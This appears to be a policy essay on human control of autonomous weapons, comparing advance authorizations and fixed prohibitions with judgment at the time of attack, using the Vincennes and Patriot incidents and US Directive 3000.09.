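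In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, John Cherry and Durward Johnson, military lawyers who taught at the US Naval War College, compare an autonomous system to a platoon of Marines, which chooses how to carry out its mission within the commander's intent, the law and the rules of engagement. They conclude that existing law and responsible state policy together give commanders enough control over autonomous weapons too.

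The comparison between a platoon and an autonomous vehicle works for limits on place and time, which both can obey, but it works less well for intent. Marines who find that their target is now a field hospital can stop without an order that mentions hospitals, because they know what the mission was for.

In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), law professor Eric Talbot Jensen argues that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires a particular analysis but does not require a human to perform it. The article lists the precautions an attacker must take, including verifying the target, choosing weapons that reduce civilian harm, and canceling an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Jensen argues that if a machine could one day do the analysis better, the law should prefer the better result.

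Jensen adds that people already attack targets they have not assessed themselves. In an example he takes from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, a fighter pilot bombs an enemy position through cloud. Specialists and a lawyer approved the target earlier, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot never sees the target or carries out a legal analysis. Article 57 covers "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so Jensen holds commanders and planners responsible as well, and sees no accountability gap when the weapon is autonomous.

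Jensen's argument is persuasive about accountability, but it supports fixed prohibitions less than it first seems to. Jensen defends a machine that can carry out the required analysis, whereas a vehicle with a preset cap on civilian deaths only applies the result of an earlier analysis. Jensen also says that an autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to information from outside or from its own sensors. The submerged vehicle receives almost no outside information, so it would have to detect any reason to cancel with its own sensors.

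### Why a person on the spot is not always better

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had an advanced air defense system, but people made the decision. The crew believed a fighter was descending toward them, while the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing. The US Navy's investigation concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role.

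A prohibition could have helped. The rule "Shall not attack an aircraft that is climbing in a civilian air corridor" is simple to check, and a monitor reading the ship's data would have blocked the launch. The Vincennes had also entered Iranian waters while chasing gunboats, the kind of movement that a geographic limit would prevent.

The same incident also contains evidence in favor of human judgment. The captain of the Sides, a US frigate a few miles from the ship where judgment failed, had decided that the aircraft was not a threat. An enemy pilot who knew about a corridor rule could also exploit it by flying along the corridor.

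The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are harder to attribute to either human judgment or preset rules, because both failed. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three aircrew. The system classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have.

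The crew had limited communications with its headquarters and about a minute to decide. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. A US Defense Science Board review of the Patriot's performance in the war found that its operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

A human could have stopped the attack, but the important judgment had been made long before, when someone set the criteria. Narrower criteria might have saved the Tornado. This suggests that a person who confirms an armed vehicle's attack at the last moment adds little unless they have time to think and some information that the software lacks. It also shows how bad an advance judgment can be when the people making it consider every possible war instead of the one the crew is in.

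### The case for judging at the time

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) make the main published case against relying on advance judgment in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, from a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross. They start from the fact that the person who activates any autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. They identify three difficulties that this creates for the law of war.

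One difficulty is that the law requires value judgments, while a weapon works with technical indicators. It is hard to quantify military advantage or determine how many civilian deaths it justifies.

The judgments also depend on circumstances. An attacker may strike an object only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A house can be a lawful target while enemy troops are using it and stop being one once they leave. An attack therefore remains lawful only if the user's assumptions about the target and its surroundings still hold when the weapon strikes.

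Even with prohibitions in place, a system's effects can be hard to predict. Boulanin and colleagues point out that even software with fixed rules can have unpredictable effects, because they depend on what is happening around it. Engineers can prove that the monitor will block every torpedo launch outside the approved area, but they can't determine from that proof which ships will be inside the area.

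The Red Cross's own position goes further. As Devitt summarizes it, the organization wants effective human supervision of autonomous weapons, with the ability to intervene and deactivate them in time, and a ban on those that apply force to people. An armed vehicle out of contact for 12 hours could not meet the demand for supervision, however carefully its limits were written.

Devitt's own medical comparison also provides some of the best evidence for this side. Advance care directives have helped some groups, including patients with dementia, but Devitt concedes that much evidence shows they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and even long conversations can't cover every possible combination of illness and treatment. Devitt answers that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions and can't change its mind about the agreement.

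That answer is only partly convincing. Patients often change their minds with good reason, because their situation has turned out differently from what they imagined. A relative or doctor also interprets a medical directive at the bedside and can ask what the patient would have wanted, but nobody on board the vehicle can do that with an advance control directive.

### How far conditions drift

Boulanin and colleagues do not reject all autonomy in weapons. They report that experts on both sides of the debate accept three kinds of control: limits on the weapon's targets, area and operating time; control over the environment, such as keeping civilians out; and supervision by a person who can intervene. Where one kind is weak, the others can make up for it.

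Nobody can keep other vessels out of international waters, and supervision of the underwater vehicle is limited to one short exchange every 12 hours. Almost everything therefore depends on the limits stored in the vehicle, which is a good reason to make them stricter than those for a weapon that someone is watching.

How strict they need to be depends on how quickly the assumptions behind them go out of date. A maritime border might move once in 50 years, in which case the chance that it moves during a 26-day stretch is about 1 in 700. The assumptions behind an attack are far less stable. Suppose the commander assumes that there is no ceasefire, that no neutral submarine has entered the area, that the convoy is still on its route, that the target still matters and that no friendly vessel has changed its plans. If each of these has a 1 percent chance per day of becoming false, independently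 of the others, the risk builds up like this:

| Time since the commander's decision | A particular assumption has failed | At least one of the five has failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 days | 3% | 14% |
| 26 days | 23% | 73% |

The 1 percent figure is invented and could be much too low in a fast-moving war, but the pattern probably holds. A judgment made in advance can be quite good for a few hours and nearly worthless after a month, even if nobody has made a mistake.

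Recent drone warfare mostly involves the short end of this scale, where very little can change between an operator's choice of target and the impact. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security. The drones could then finish the attack by themselves if they lost the radio link.

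Some reports describe weapons that leave more to the software, but they offer little evidence. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. According to a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones without a data link against retreating fighters. Some analysts inferred that the drones had chosen their own targets, which the manufacturer disputes. Neither account establishes what the commanders had decided before launch or how long that decision remained sound, so these cases can't settle the argument.

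There is also a legal disagreement about when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues argue that it begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that matches the weapon's target profile is in danger. Others would say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target.

If the attack starts at activation, the commander judges the attack itself when releasing the weapon, which helps the case for deciding in advance. But the attack then lasts as long as the authorization does. For a 12-hour authorization, the commander would have to judge the possible civilian harm across the whole area within reach, which extends 36 nautical miles plus the torpedo's range. If the attack starts at target selection, the area is much smaller, but no person is available to judge the attack when it begins. Both readings favor short authorizations for small areas.

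Engineers can also have the vehicle check whether conditions have changed. In Devitt's scheme, the system compares what its sensors detect with the information that planners gave it, and identifies any difference. For the armed variant, this could become the requirement "The vehicle shall not use force if it detects more than twice as much shipping as the mission plan predicts." Heavy traffic doesn't prove that an attack would be wrong, but it does show that the commander expected different conditions. The vehicle's sensors can't detect a ceasefire, however, so this kind of check can replace only some of the contact with a person.

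### Whether refusing to act is enough

Defenders of prohibitions can argue that drift matters little if the vehicle does not act in any doubtful case. This argument is strong for the use of force, because the worst direct result of not firing is usually a missed chance to hit a target.

The reply works only if the vehicle detects its own uncertainty. When an old assumption stops being true and the vehicle doesn't detect the change, every condition in the authorization still appears to be met, and the default ban lifts as designed. The Patriot crew's system, for example, misclassified the Tornado without registering any uncertainty, and the classification met the criteria for firing.

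Refusing to act is also a poor default when the action is not an attack. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel near a stranded boat should help the people on board, even if helping reveals its position. If the notional vehicle does nothing, it has obeyed all its prohibitions, but the people may drown. A human captain would have to explain that choice. Devitt argues that commanders must also take responsibility for failures to act, so they should decide such cases in advance rather than rely on the default.

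The drone maker DJI's experience shows how a strict default can obstruct legitimate flights. For years, its software prevented many of its drones from taking off or flying in some restricted areas, such as those around major airports, unless the pilot had special permission. In January 2025, the company replaced these enforced zones in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, a year after making a similar change in much of Europe. DJI argued that the pilot bears final responsibility, and that the old system had delayed legitimate flights, including some by emergency services.

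Critics objected that careless pilots would now fly where the software used to stop them. Days before the US change, a small drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and put it out of service. Both arguments have some force, because a fixed limit stops rescue teams as well as careless pilots, while a warning works only if the pilot heeds it.

DJI could return the decision to pilots because each of its drones normally has one. The notional vehicle has nobody to warn between contacts, so an enforced limit is still the better choice for the border. But DJI's experience suggests that limits regularly need exceptions, and that people will press for a limit's removal if it has too few. After each mission, a program could ask operators which prohibitions interfered with sensible actions, and consider adding exceptions before the next one.

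### The US standard and its revision

US policy does not choose between the two positions. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Just Security notes that the phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016, US diplomats said this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. Other factors include the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail.

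Fasano and Silva quote the standard as also covering "autonomous decision-making", but the directive's requirement applies only to the use of force. They can reasonably apply the idea to an unarmed vehicle, but a program that does so should record this as its own choice, since the directive does not require it.

The wording may also change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update, due by September 3. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Department of War met the deadline.

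The sentence ordering the update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It doesn't mention human judgment, although it also refers to a policy elsewhere in the memorandum. The omission could matter because a vehicle can respect the chain of command by carrying a valid authorization, even if nobody has thought about the attack for weeks. Congress may add its own requirements, since a Senate committee has approved rules on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

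Engineers can't test a vehicle against the word "appropriate", whatever the final text says, so a program has to specify who must judge what, and how recently. For the armed variant, the requirement might be: "The vehicle shall not use force unless the force commander has reviewed the target type, the area and the expected civilian harm within the past 12 hours." The monitor can check the time and signature on that review, but not whether the commander gave it any thought.
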